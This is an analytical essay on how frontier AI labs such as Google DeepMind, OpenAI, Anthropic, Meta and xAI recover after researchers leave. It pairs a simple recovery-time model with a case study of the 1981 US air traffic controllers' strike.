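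Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on 30 September, eight weeks after the August departures. It scored 53 on a broad index of model ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model above its small, cheap Flash tier had scored 30.

If Argon took seven months, about three quarters of the work came before the August departures and half before Shazeer left. Hassabis had told staff in his August letter that Gemini 4 was under way and going well, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌AI一夜巨震，Gemini换帅，首席科学家带三个大牛出走创业* (2026). Argon therefore shows that Google could finish a model without its former technical leads, but it doesn't show that Google can plan the next one equally well.

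*Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found Argon disappointing in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate.

Google's later models were also strong. According to Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026), Carbon had the best benchmark results in the industry when Google announced it in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third overall on 18 November, behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so the four probably share much of their groundwork.

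Google had fallen behind before most of these people left. Kahn wrote in June that its models no longer held the top places on leaderboards, and SemiAnalysis dated the start of the decline to November 2025. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a major model for June, but the expected model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out.

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on coding being given too little priority, according to *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026). Mills cited low morale as another cause. Researchers may therefore have left partly because Google was falling behind, rather than the other way round. Neon's results fit the engineers' explanation. Once Google concentrated on coding, it caught up, scoring 59 on an index of coding agents against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

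In August SemiAnalysis called Gemini 3 Pro "the peak" for Google's models, but Argon proved that wrong within two months. SemiAnalysis also argued that Google's cloud business had won out over Gemini in their long competition for computing power. That could still matter, because having less computing power for research would mostly affect models that Google has yet to train.

Google DeepMind's hiring has slowed relative to its departures over several years. In the second quarter of 2023, the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, according to figures from the data company Zeki published by Fortune (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. The lab was still growing, but about half of its hires replaced people who had left. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta.

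Zeki also found that 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, with Anthropic hiring the most. Google's closest competitors therefore gain researchers even when Google replaces everyone who leaves.

### Two labs founded by people who left OpenAI

Anthropic shows how fast a small, experienced group can build a competitive lab. Its founders had trained GPT-3 and knew how OpenAI worked. They had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022, about 18 months after they began, but held it back. They released Claude in March 2023, after 25 months. A year later, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks Anthropic reported.

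Anthropic had only 85 employees in early 2023, which suggests that a lab can recover from losing most of its people if it keeps the right few dozen and can pay for computing. Such a lab would have a head start because it would already have code, data and chips. But it would also have products and customers to support, which Anthropic didn't have in 2021.

Building a lab was also cheaper then. Anthropic had raised about $700 million by the spring of 2022, which was enough to train a leading model at the time but would not be enough in 2026. It did most of its early hiring before companies began offering researchers tens of millions of dollars.

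Thinking Machines Lab started similarly but has had a harder time. Fletcher and Khan list seven founders, led by Murati. Most had worked on GPT-4o, especially its post-training, the stage after pre-training that shapes how a model behaves. The lab announced its launch in February 2025.

Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left for OpenAI in January 2026, and Zoph had left OpenAI again by June, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In late July, Weng announced that she was leaving, citing her health and a wish for a more focused job. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), so the lab had lost more than half of its founders.

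Thinking Machines Lab still finished a large model. Its *Inkling* (2026) introduced the first model the lab had trained from scratch, with weights released for anyone to use. The model came out on 15 July, six months after Zoph and Metz left and two weeks before Weng's announcement. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the lab itself admitted Inkling wasn't the best model available.

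The departures do not fully account for this. The lab had far less computing power than the leaders, and it designed Inkling for companies to adapt to their own needs rather than to win benchmarks. It released a public model only 17 months after the lab launched, eight months faster than Anthropic. But the best models had improved so much by 2026 that even this faster start left it further behind them than Anthropic had been.

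### Meta and xAI rebuild

Meta's new superintelligence team is the best example of a lab rebuilding quickly through hiring. Meta announced the team at the end of June 2025 and recruited more than 50 people in about ten weeks. It released the team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the announcement, and later released a Muse agent.

Meta's nine months is close to the minimum implied by the earlier estimates. Hiring someone from a nearby rival takes about ten weeks and a training cycle takes about seven months, which left newcomers hardly any time to learn the job. Meta could probably move this fast because many of its recruits had done the same work at other labs. It also already had thousands of engineers, plenty of chips and its own data, and needed to replace only the people at the top of its research organisation.

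Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's best released model trailed those of Meta, xAI and several other labs. This comparison slightly overstated Meta's position, because the Google model was one of the small Flash models. By November, Google's Neon ranked above every model from Meta and xAI. Meta's spending had made it competitive again but had not put it in the lead.

Sources disagree about whether Meta's wider research staff grew. Zeki counted three arrivals for every departure in 2025, while the People in AI figures cited earlier show slightly more research scientists leaving than joining in one year. Zeki and People in AI probably counted different jobs over different periods. If People in AI's figures are more accurate, Meta improved its models while its wider research staff stayed about the same size.

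xAI lost its founders more gradually. Elon Musk started the company in 2023 with 11 others, and by the end of March 2026 all 11 had left. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI that February. In March Musk said that xAI had not been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor later added a whole company of programmers who worked on AI tools.

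By August, less than five months after its last co-founder left, xAI also had a model ahead of Google's best released one. The company may have been finishing work the founders had started. The founders also left over about two years, which gave others time to take over their jobs. And xAI kept its computing power, including the Colossus data centre, which it built in 122 days, according to Fletcher and Khan.

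### Comparing the cases

The shares in the table are rough because labs don't publish the size of their research staff, so some rows use a smaller group for which there are figures. Where people left over several months, the last column shows which departure is used as the starting point.

| Case | Who left or arrived | Share | What the lab did | Months to next competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
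| OpenAI, 2020–21 | Founders of Anthropic left | 6 of the 31 GPT-3 authors | Carried on with remaining staff | 4 (Codex), 25 (GPT-4) |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Almost nobody left | Over 90% of all staff threatened to | Reinstated Altman | 6 (GPT-4o) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Murati, Weng and others left | About 3% of research staff | Promoted insiders, hired quickly, closed one safety team | 4 from May (o1), 9 from November (GPT-5) |
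| Google, June–August 2026 | Eight senior researchers left | Under 1% of research staff | Promoted an insider | 2 from August (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Thinking Machines, 2025–26 | Four co-founders left | More than half of the founding group | Carried on with remaining staff | None yet (Inkling came 6 months after the January exits) |
| Meta, from mid-2025 | More than 50 researchers and engineers arrived | Small part of research staff | Built a new group around them | 9 (Muse Spark) |
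| xAI, 2024–26 | 11 co-founders left | All the founders except Musk | Joined SpaceX and rebuilt | Under 5 from the last exit |
| Anthropic, from 2021 | Former OpenAI researchers arrived | The whole lab | Built everything from scratch | 25 (Claude) |

The shortest times in the last column are the least informative. Codex, GPT-4o, o1, Argon and xAI's model all came out within seven months of the departures, so earlier work probably contributed to all of them. Only GPT-4, GPT-5, Muse Spark and Claude came out late enough for the new or remaining team to have done most of the work. Two of the labs that made these four models had to build a new research group. The one backed by a rich company took 9 months, and the one that started from nothing took 25 months.

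The table may also make recovery look easier than it is, because it includes only labs that people still write about. A start-up that lost its leaders and then closed or sold itself would not appear.

### Did computing power and middle ranks make the difference?

OpenAI lost leaders in 2021 and 2024, as did Google in 2026, but both labs released competitive models after each loss. Each time, the lab kept its computing power and most of its middle ranks, the experienced researchers who lead small teams and carry out the leaders' plans. When a leader leaves, these researchers can keep projects running, and one of them can take over.

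Hassabis made this argument himself after the June departures, saying Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*). He had a strong incentive to reassure investors, but the models that followed suggest he was right about the near term. Google also had the money to supply its researchers with chips. The Week's *Google* (2026) quoted CNBC as saying the company planned to spend $205 billion in 2026.

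Groups that lost leaders and colleagues together did worse. OpenAI's superalignment team lost both of its heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and the company closed it instead of rebuilding it. The reason was probably OpenAI's priorities more than a shortage of candidates, since Leike said when he resigned that the company had put products ahead of safety. Thinking Machines lost more than half of its founding group and has not yet produced a leading model, but it has also always had less computing power than its rivals.

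xAI is harder to fit into this pattern. It lost every founder except Musk, and still had a better model than Google's best released one by August. Perhaps its middle ranks stayed, or perhaps a huge data centre and a new owner with money made up for many of the people who left. Without a count of xAI's research staff, outsiders can't tell which.

Computing power and mid-level staff alone were not enough for Meta. It had plenty of both in early 2025, but its Llama 4 models still disappointed developers. It became competitive only after it hired new leaders and experienced researchers to work with them. A lab therefore needs good people to choose its research directions, but it can replace them much faster when the rest of the organisation is intact.

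The labs with the most computing power also had the most money and employees and were more attractive to recruits. Any of these advantages could have helped them recover, and eight cases are too few to separate their effects.

### Do labs shrug off departures?

Many people conclude from OpenAI's success after 2021 that departures hardly matter, while others conclude from Google's troubles in 2026 that losing researchers makes a lab lose its lead. One way to test these views is to check whether a lab's models got worse relative to its rivals' between 7 and 14 months after the researchers left.

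OpenAI fared well after the 2020–21 departures. No rival released a clearly better language model over the next year, and GPT-4 led the field at release. Its results after the 2024 departures were mixed. GPT-5 was competitive, but Google overtook OpenAI a few months later. It is too early to judge how Google has fared after its own departures. Its worst period came before or during them, so they can't have caused most of it.

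This suggests that a large lab can lose a few leaders without a visible fall in the quality of its models, at least for several months. It doesn't support the stronger claim that labs can lose anyone without such a fall, because none of the large labs in the table lost even a tenth of its research staff at once, as far as outsiders can tell. The one that nearly lost almost everyone gave in after five days.

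Departures can also hurt a lab by strengthening its competitors. OpenAI replaced the researchers who founded Anthropic well enough to build GPT-4, but those researchers went on to build Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $30 billion and passed OpenAI's, according to 宁. Part of the harm to OpenAI thus appeared five years after the split, and years after it had regained its research capacity. Not all of Anthropic's revenue is a loss to OpenAI, because some of it might have gone to Google or another rival if Anthropic had never existed.

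The generation of models after Gemini 4 will be a better test of how Google fares without Dean and Vinyals. If the company needs seven months to prepare, train and refine a model, the first one it makes entirely without them can't appear before March 2027.

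## How long would recovery take after losing a tenth, half or nearly all of the researchers?

A lab with 1,000 researchers would probably need about ten months to recover from losing a tenth of them, and a little under two years to recover from losing half. If it lost nine in ten, recovery would take almost three years at the same hiring rate, which it probably couldn't match after so large a loss. These figures are illustrations from a simple model rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the inputs at a frontier lab.

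### A simple model

Suppose a lab has *N* researchers and a share *d* of them leave at once. The model needs five more numbers.

- *L* is the delay in months before the first replacements arrive.
- *h* is the number of researchers the lab then gains each month, after replacing its ordinary attrition.
- *T* is the ramp-up time in months, during which a newcomer's output rises steadily from zero.
- *q* is the output a newcomer finally reaches, as a fraction of a departed colleague's.
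- *c* is the share of one experienced person's time that each newcomer takes up during ramp-up.

After *t* months the lab has hired *h*(*t* − *L*) people. Those who arrived in the last *T* months are on average halfway through their ramp-up, so they do half of what they will eventually do. Together the newcomers do the work of *qh*(*t* − *L* − *T*/2) departed colleagues. At any time *hT* of them are still learning, which costs their colleagues *chT* of work. The lab has recovered when the newcomers' work, minus this teaching, equals the *dN* of work that it lost. Solving for *t* gives the recovery time:

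*t* = *L* + *T*/2 + *dN*/(*qh*) + *cT*/*q*

The first term is the wait before anyone arrives, and the second is the time lost because newcomers start slowly. The third is the months of hiring needed to replace the lost work, and the last is the extra hiring needed to make up for time spent teaching newcomers. The formula holds only if *t* is at least *L* + *T*, because before then even the first newcomers are still learning.

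The table uses *N* = 1,000, *L* = 3, *T* = 6, *h* = 40, *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2. The last column gives the total work the lab loses before it recovers, in months of its former output.

| Share lost | Delay and slow start | Hiring | Teaching | Recovery time | Work missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 2.8 months | 1.3 months | 10 months | 0.9 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 13.9 months | 1.3 months | 21 months | 7 months |
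| 90% | 6 months | 25 months | 1.3 months | 32 months | 18 months |

Recovery time grows more slowly than the number of researchers lost, because the first, second and fourth terms add up to about seven months however many people leave. But the amount of missed work grows faster, because more positions are empty and filling them all takes longer. If a lab loses half of its researchers instead of a tenth, it loses five times as many people but misses about eight times as much work.

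The lab also has to grow beyond its old size. By month 21 it has hired about 730 people to replace 500, because many of them are still learning and none quite matches a departed colleague. If it stopped hiring at its old size of 1,000 researchers, it would level off at 95% of its former capacity. The lab could instead hire only as many people as it needs in the long run (about 560 after a loss of half) and wait for the last of them to finish learning, which would add less than two months to the recovery.

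### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time. The ranges come from the earlier estimates of hiring speed, ramp-up time and the effect of AI. A rate of 20 hires a month is about what Meta managed when it was recruiting star researchers, and 80 is somewhat below the estimate for Anthropic in 2026.

| Input | Range | Recovery from 10% loss | From 50% loss | From 90% loss |
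|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires per month (*h*) | 80 to 20 | 9–13 months | 14–35 months | 20–57 months |
| Delay (*L*) | 2 to 8 months | 9–15 months | 20–26 months | 31–37 months |
| Ramp-up time (*T*) | 2 to 12 months | 7–14 months | 18–26 months | 29–37 months |
| Newcomers' final output (*q*) | 0.95 to 0.7 | 10–11 months | 20–26 months | 31–40 months |
| Teaching (*c*) | 0.06 to 0.25 | 9–10 months | 20–22 months | 31–33 months |

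The hiring rate affects recovery time far more than any other factor after a large loss, but after a small one, the delay before recruits start and the time they need to become fully productive matter more. A lab that has lost 100 people should therefore look for recruits who can start soon and already know the work, even if it finds fewer of them.

Ramp-up time would matter more if the lab could hire only new graduates. With a ramp-up of 24 months, recovery from a loss of half takes 34 months instead of 21.

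The lab recovers from losing half of its researchers in about ten months if every input takes its best value, and in four and a half years if every input takes its worst. Neither extreme is likely, but bad values tend to occur together. A lab with a damaged reputation would hire more slowly, accept weaker candidates and take more people who need a long time to learn.

### When hiring depends on who is left

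In the model so far, a lab with 100 remaining researchers can hire as fast as one with 900. This is the model's least realistic assumption, because researchers have to judge the candidates. A better version makes a lab's hiring proportional to its current number of researchers. The table compares a constant 40 hires a month with growth of 6% a month, Cohere's rate in 2023, and 9% a month, Anthropic's more recent rate.

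| Share lost | 40 hires a month | 6% growth | 9% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 21 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 32 months | 48 months | 35 months |

At 6% monthly growth, the change barely affects the first two rows but adds 16 months to recovery from a near-total loss. A lab with 100 researchers left makes only six hires in its first month and takes about a year to double in size. Even this pace is optimistic, because it assumes that newcomers can interview candidates at once and that people still want to join.

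Buying a team would therefore help much more after a near-total loss than after a loss of half. Suppose the lab acquires 40 experienced researchers at the end of the three-month delay, and they are productive immediately. At 6% growth, this shortens recovery from a 90% loss by almost six months, because the 40 can also judge and teach others. After a 50% loss, it saves only about six weeks.

### If AI lets the lab manage with 70% of its staff

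Suppose AI systems improve so much after the departure that 700 researchers can do what 1,000 did before. The lab then has to replace 300 fewer people, which saves about eight months at 40 hires a month. It recovers from losing half of its researchers in 13 months instead of 21, and from losing 90% in 24 months instead of 32. If it loses 10%, it doesn't need to replace anyone. The improvement could arrive gradually and save as much time, provided the lab has all of it by month 13 after losing half, or by month 24 after losing 90%.

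How much time AI saves depends on who left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of human labour can hold back research if AI agents help with only some parts of the process. If AI replaces 30% of experimenters but none of the engineers who run the largest training jobs, a lab that has lost those engineers will need just as long to fill the posts that are holding it up.

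*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI system so useful that the leading company, if forced to choose, would fire its human software engineers rather than stop using AI to code. If a lab had such a system, it could lose many of its programmers without replacing them, though it would still need people to decide what to build.

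The model also assumes that a lab with half of its researchers does half of its former research. This may be too pessimistic, because research also depends on computing power, and the lab still has all of its chips. How much this helps depends on how easily computing power can replace researchers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this elasticity for frontier labs in two ways. In its main model, labs could easily substitute one for the other, but they could barely do so in a second model, which accounted for experiments becoming larger as frontier models grow.

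If chips can easily substitute for researchers, the remaining researchers can use the spare chips to make up for some of the missing people. If substitution is nearly impossible, the result depends on whether the lab was short of chips or researchers before the departures. A lab with too few chips for its researchers' experiments could lose some of those researchers with little effect on its output, while a lab with chips to spare would lose output in proportion to the staff it lost.

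There is some evidence that chips were scarce. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They guessed that giving every employee 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, would speed up progress only 2 to 20 times despite the 900-fold increase in labour, mainly because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

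But losing researchers could still do a lot of harm. A hundredth copy of a researcher may add almost nothing even if the original is indispensable. The interviews also took place in March 2024, when labs had far fewer chips and much weaker AI agents. People's attention has since become a limit at Anthropic, so losing staff might hurt a lab more today.

### What the model leaves out

The formula counts every researcher equally, although a few may matter far more than the rest. In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of forum comments, Coelho asked in July 2026 how many researchers at the top labs would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI progress over the next year. Coelho assumed that someone who knew every researcher's record could choose who quit, and that the labs could immediately hire replacements.

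One person replied with 75% confidence that the answer was between 100 and 1,000, after raising the low end from 25. They guessed that the three largest American labs would soon have 25,000 employees and assumed that the top 1–10% contribute much more than everyone else. They admitted to having no relevant knowledge, so the estimate mainly illustrates how wide the guesses are. If a third of those 25,000 people do research and all contribute equally, halving the labs' research would take about 4,200 departures, even if nobody were replaced.

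Coelho also wondered whether researchers' contributions follow the 80–20 rule, under which a fifth of the people do four fifths of the work. If the same split repeats within that top fifth, and within each successive top fifth, then out of every 1,000 researchers, about seven do half the work and the top 100 do 73% of it. Losing those 100 would then be like losing 730 average researchers, and recovery would take about 27 months rather than ten.

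The models that OpenAI and Google released after losing senior researchers are weak evidence that research is not that concentrated in a few people, or that less senior researchers can take over. Still, losing the best 10% of a lab's researchers would clearly be worse than losing a random 10%.

The formula also treats a lab's output as the sum of what individuals do. Axios points out that research programmes depend on trust and long-standing teams, and that frequent departures unsettle those who stay. If the new teams never work together as well as the old ones, *q* stays low however good each newcomer is. If unsettled colleagues then resign, *h* falls too.

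The best evidence on how well an outside hire substitutes for a particular person comes from Jäger and Heining (2022). *How Substitutable Are Workers?* uses German social security records to study about 34,000 firms, each with 3 to 30 full-time employees, in which a worker died unexpectedly. It compares each firm with a similar one where nobody had died to isolate the effect of the death.

After a worker died, firms made on average 0.40 extra hires in the first year, then 0.22 and 0.08 in the next two. The total is below one partly because some of the workers who died would have left anyway, so it doesn't mean that most posts stayed empty. Employment was back to normal by the second year. About a quarter of the extra hiring was for a different occupation from the dead worker's. The firms also raised their remaining workers' pay by about 0.6% in the first year and kept more of them. The raise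 suggests that replacing the dead workers was not easy, because a firm that could easily hire someone else would not change what it paid the others.

From these responses, Jäger and Heining estimated that replacing a worker costs about two years of that worker's salary. This is much more than the month or so of pay usually estimated from employer surveys, because it includes the cost of keeping colleagues and the value of what the lost worker knew. It is also less certain, because it depends on an economic model, and an alternative version of the model gave about one year's salary. Each extra hire also cost more when hiring was faster, so a lab that wants to double *h* should expect to pay more than twice as much.

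Specialists were harder to replace where few others nearby did the same job. When someone in a specialised occupation died, firms made 0.36 extra hires where the occupation was scarce and 0.48 where it was common. This gap could be partly chance. The effect on pay was clearer, as colleagues in the same occupation gained about €440 a year where specialists were scarce and €111 where they were common.

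When someone in a highly specialised occupation died, colleagues in other occupations earned about €360 a year less, presumably because they were less useful without the specialist. Experimenters at a lab may likewise get less done if nobody can run the final training, an effect the model ignores. But each of these firms lost only one person and had a dozen or so others to share the work.

### The air traffic controllers of 1981

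The best-documented mass replacement of specialists happened outside AI. On 3 August 1981, most American air traffic controllers went on strike. Two days later, President Reagan dismissed those who had not returned to work. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers employed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or about two thirds, had walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board.

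During the controllers' strike, the FAA kept aircraft flying with stopgap staff. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* counted about 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 non-striking controllers, with some 500 military controllers as backup. The system could still handle 75–83% of its previous scheduled airline traffic, partly because the FAA restricted flights and merged sections of airspace so that each controller covered a larger area. Output therefore fell much less than staff numbers, at least at first.

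The FAA struggled to find good applicants, though many people applied. In New York alone, 1,763 people applied in the first five hours. Broach (1998), in *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992*, reports that the FAA tested more than 400,000 applicants over the following decade. It had previously relied on former military controllers and people who knew someone in the job, but these sources were now too small, and bad publicity after the strike made the job less appealing.

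Training took much longer than recruiting. Before the strike, a controller needed four to five years to become fully qualified, according to the General Accounting Office's report *Aviation Safety* (1986). The government waived some rules and cut this time by about half. But only about half of the new hires passed their training, partly because fewer of them had aviation experience. Jetwhine (2026), an aviation blog, quotes an FAA official as saying that almost 28,000 people had entered the screening programme by 1992, or about five for every two controllers dismissed.

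In the model, every hire succeeds. If half of a lab's hires failed, *h* would drop from 40 to 20, and recovering from the loss of half its researchers would take 35 months. Labs can hire people with a record of similar work, so their failure rate should be much lower.

The FAA also ran short of instructors. By 1985 some trainees were learning from other trainees. One controller, fully qualified for only eight months, was training a second student and felt unready to teach anyone. In 1987 GAO found that some facilities still lacked enough qualified instructors, even with overtime. Overtime across the system had risen from 377,000 hours in fiscal year 1980 to 908,000 in 1985.

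Rehiring the dismissed controllers would have brought back experienced people, but in 1986 GAO found that more than 60% of the workforce at the time opposed rehiring any of them, as did 85% of managers at the largest facilities. Researchers who stayed at a lab after colleagues left in protest might be less opposed to rehiring them, since many would share their concerns.

The date of recovery depends heavily on the measure.

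| Measure | When the FAA reached it | Years after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic at 74 major facilities above its 1981 level | First half of 1985 | 4 |
| Total number of controllers above its level before the strike | By September 1990 | 9 |
| Official end of the recovery | Mid-1992 | 11 |
| As many fully qualified controllers as before | About 1995, at the 1990 rate of progress | 14 |

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) reports that the FAA had 17,200 controllers in 1990, but only 10,800 were fully qualified, and it was adding about 500 fully qualified controllers a year. Before the strike, 13,200 of its 16,200 controllers had been fully qualified. Flights had increased by almost a third since 1981, so the old number would no longer have been enough. Ten years after the strike, the agency was about 700 controllers short of its updated goal of 18,300, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

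Traffic recovered before the FAA had replaced the people it lost, because the remaining staff worked harder. In 1985 the agency had only 8,315 fully qualified controllers. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organisation that GAO consulted, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. A lab might similarly release models on schedule while its overworked staff missed problems.

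The formula would have underestimated how long the FAA took to recover. By November 1985 about 13,400 candidates had entered its academy, or about 260 a month, of whom about 130 would pass. If the FAA had to replace 8,200 fully qualified controllers, the delay was three months, the ramp-up took 27 months, the newcomers became as good as those they replaced and *c* was still 0.2, the formula gives seven years. After nine years the FAA was still 2,400 fully qualified controllers short.

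Part of the gap arises because the 130 a month doesn't subtract controllers who retired, whereas *h* should. The FAA also believed it had employed too many controllers before the strike and at first planned for a smaller workforce. A lab that decided it could manage with fewer researchers would likewise take longer to regain its old numbers, but that wouldn't necessarily mean it had failed to recover.

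A frontier lab should recover much faster than the FAA did, because it can hire people who already do similar work and need months rather than years to learn the rest. After the FAA dismissed most of its controllers, it had few places to find trained civilian replacements. Its experience is a better guide to what would happen if researchers left every frontier lab at once.

Higher pay did little to ease this shortage. From 1989 the FAA paid controllers up to 20% extra to work at nine busy facilities. After almost two years, 45% of the staff added at eight of them were new hires, not the experienced people the FAA had hoped to attract. Only two of the radar facilities gained experienced controllers, 13 at Chicago's O'Hare and 4 in southern California. Of the 14 experienced controllers who transferred to the New York radar facility, 8 came from the nearby towers at Kennedy and La Guardia airports,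 where controllers did not get the extra pay.
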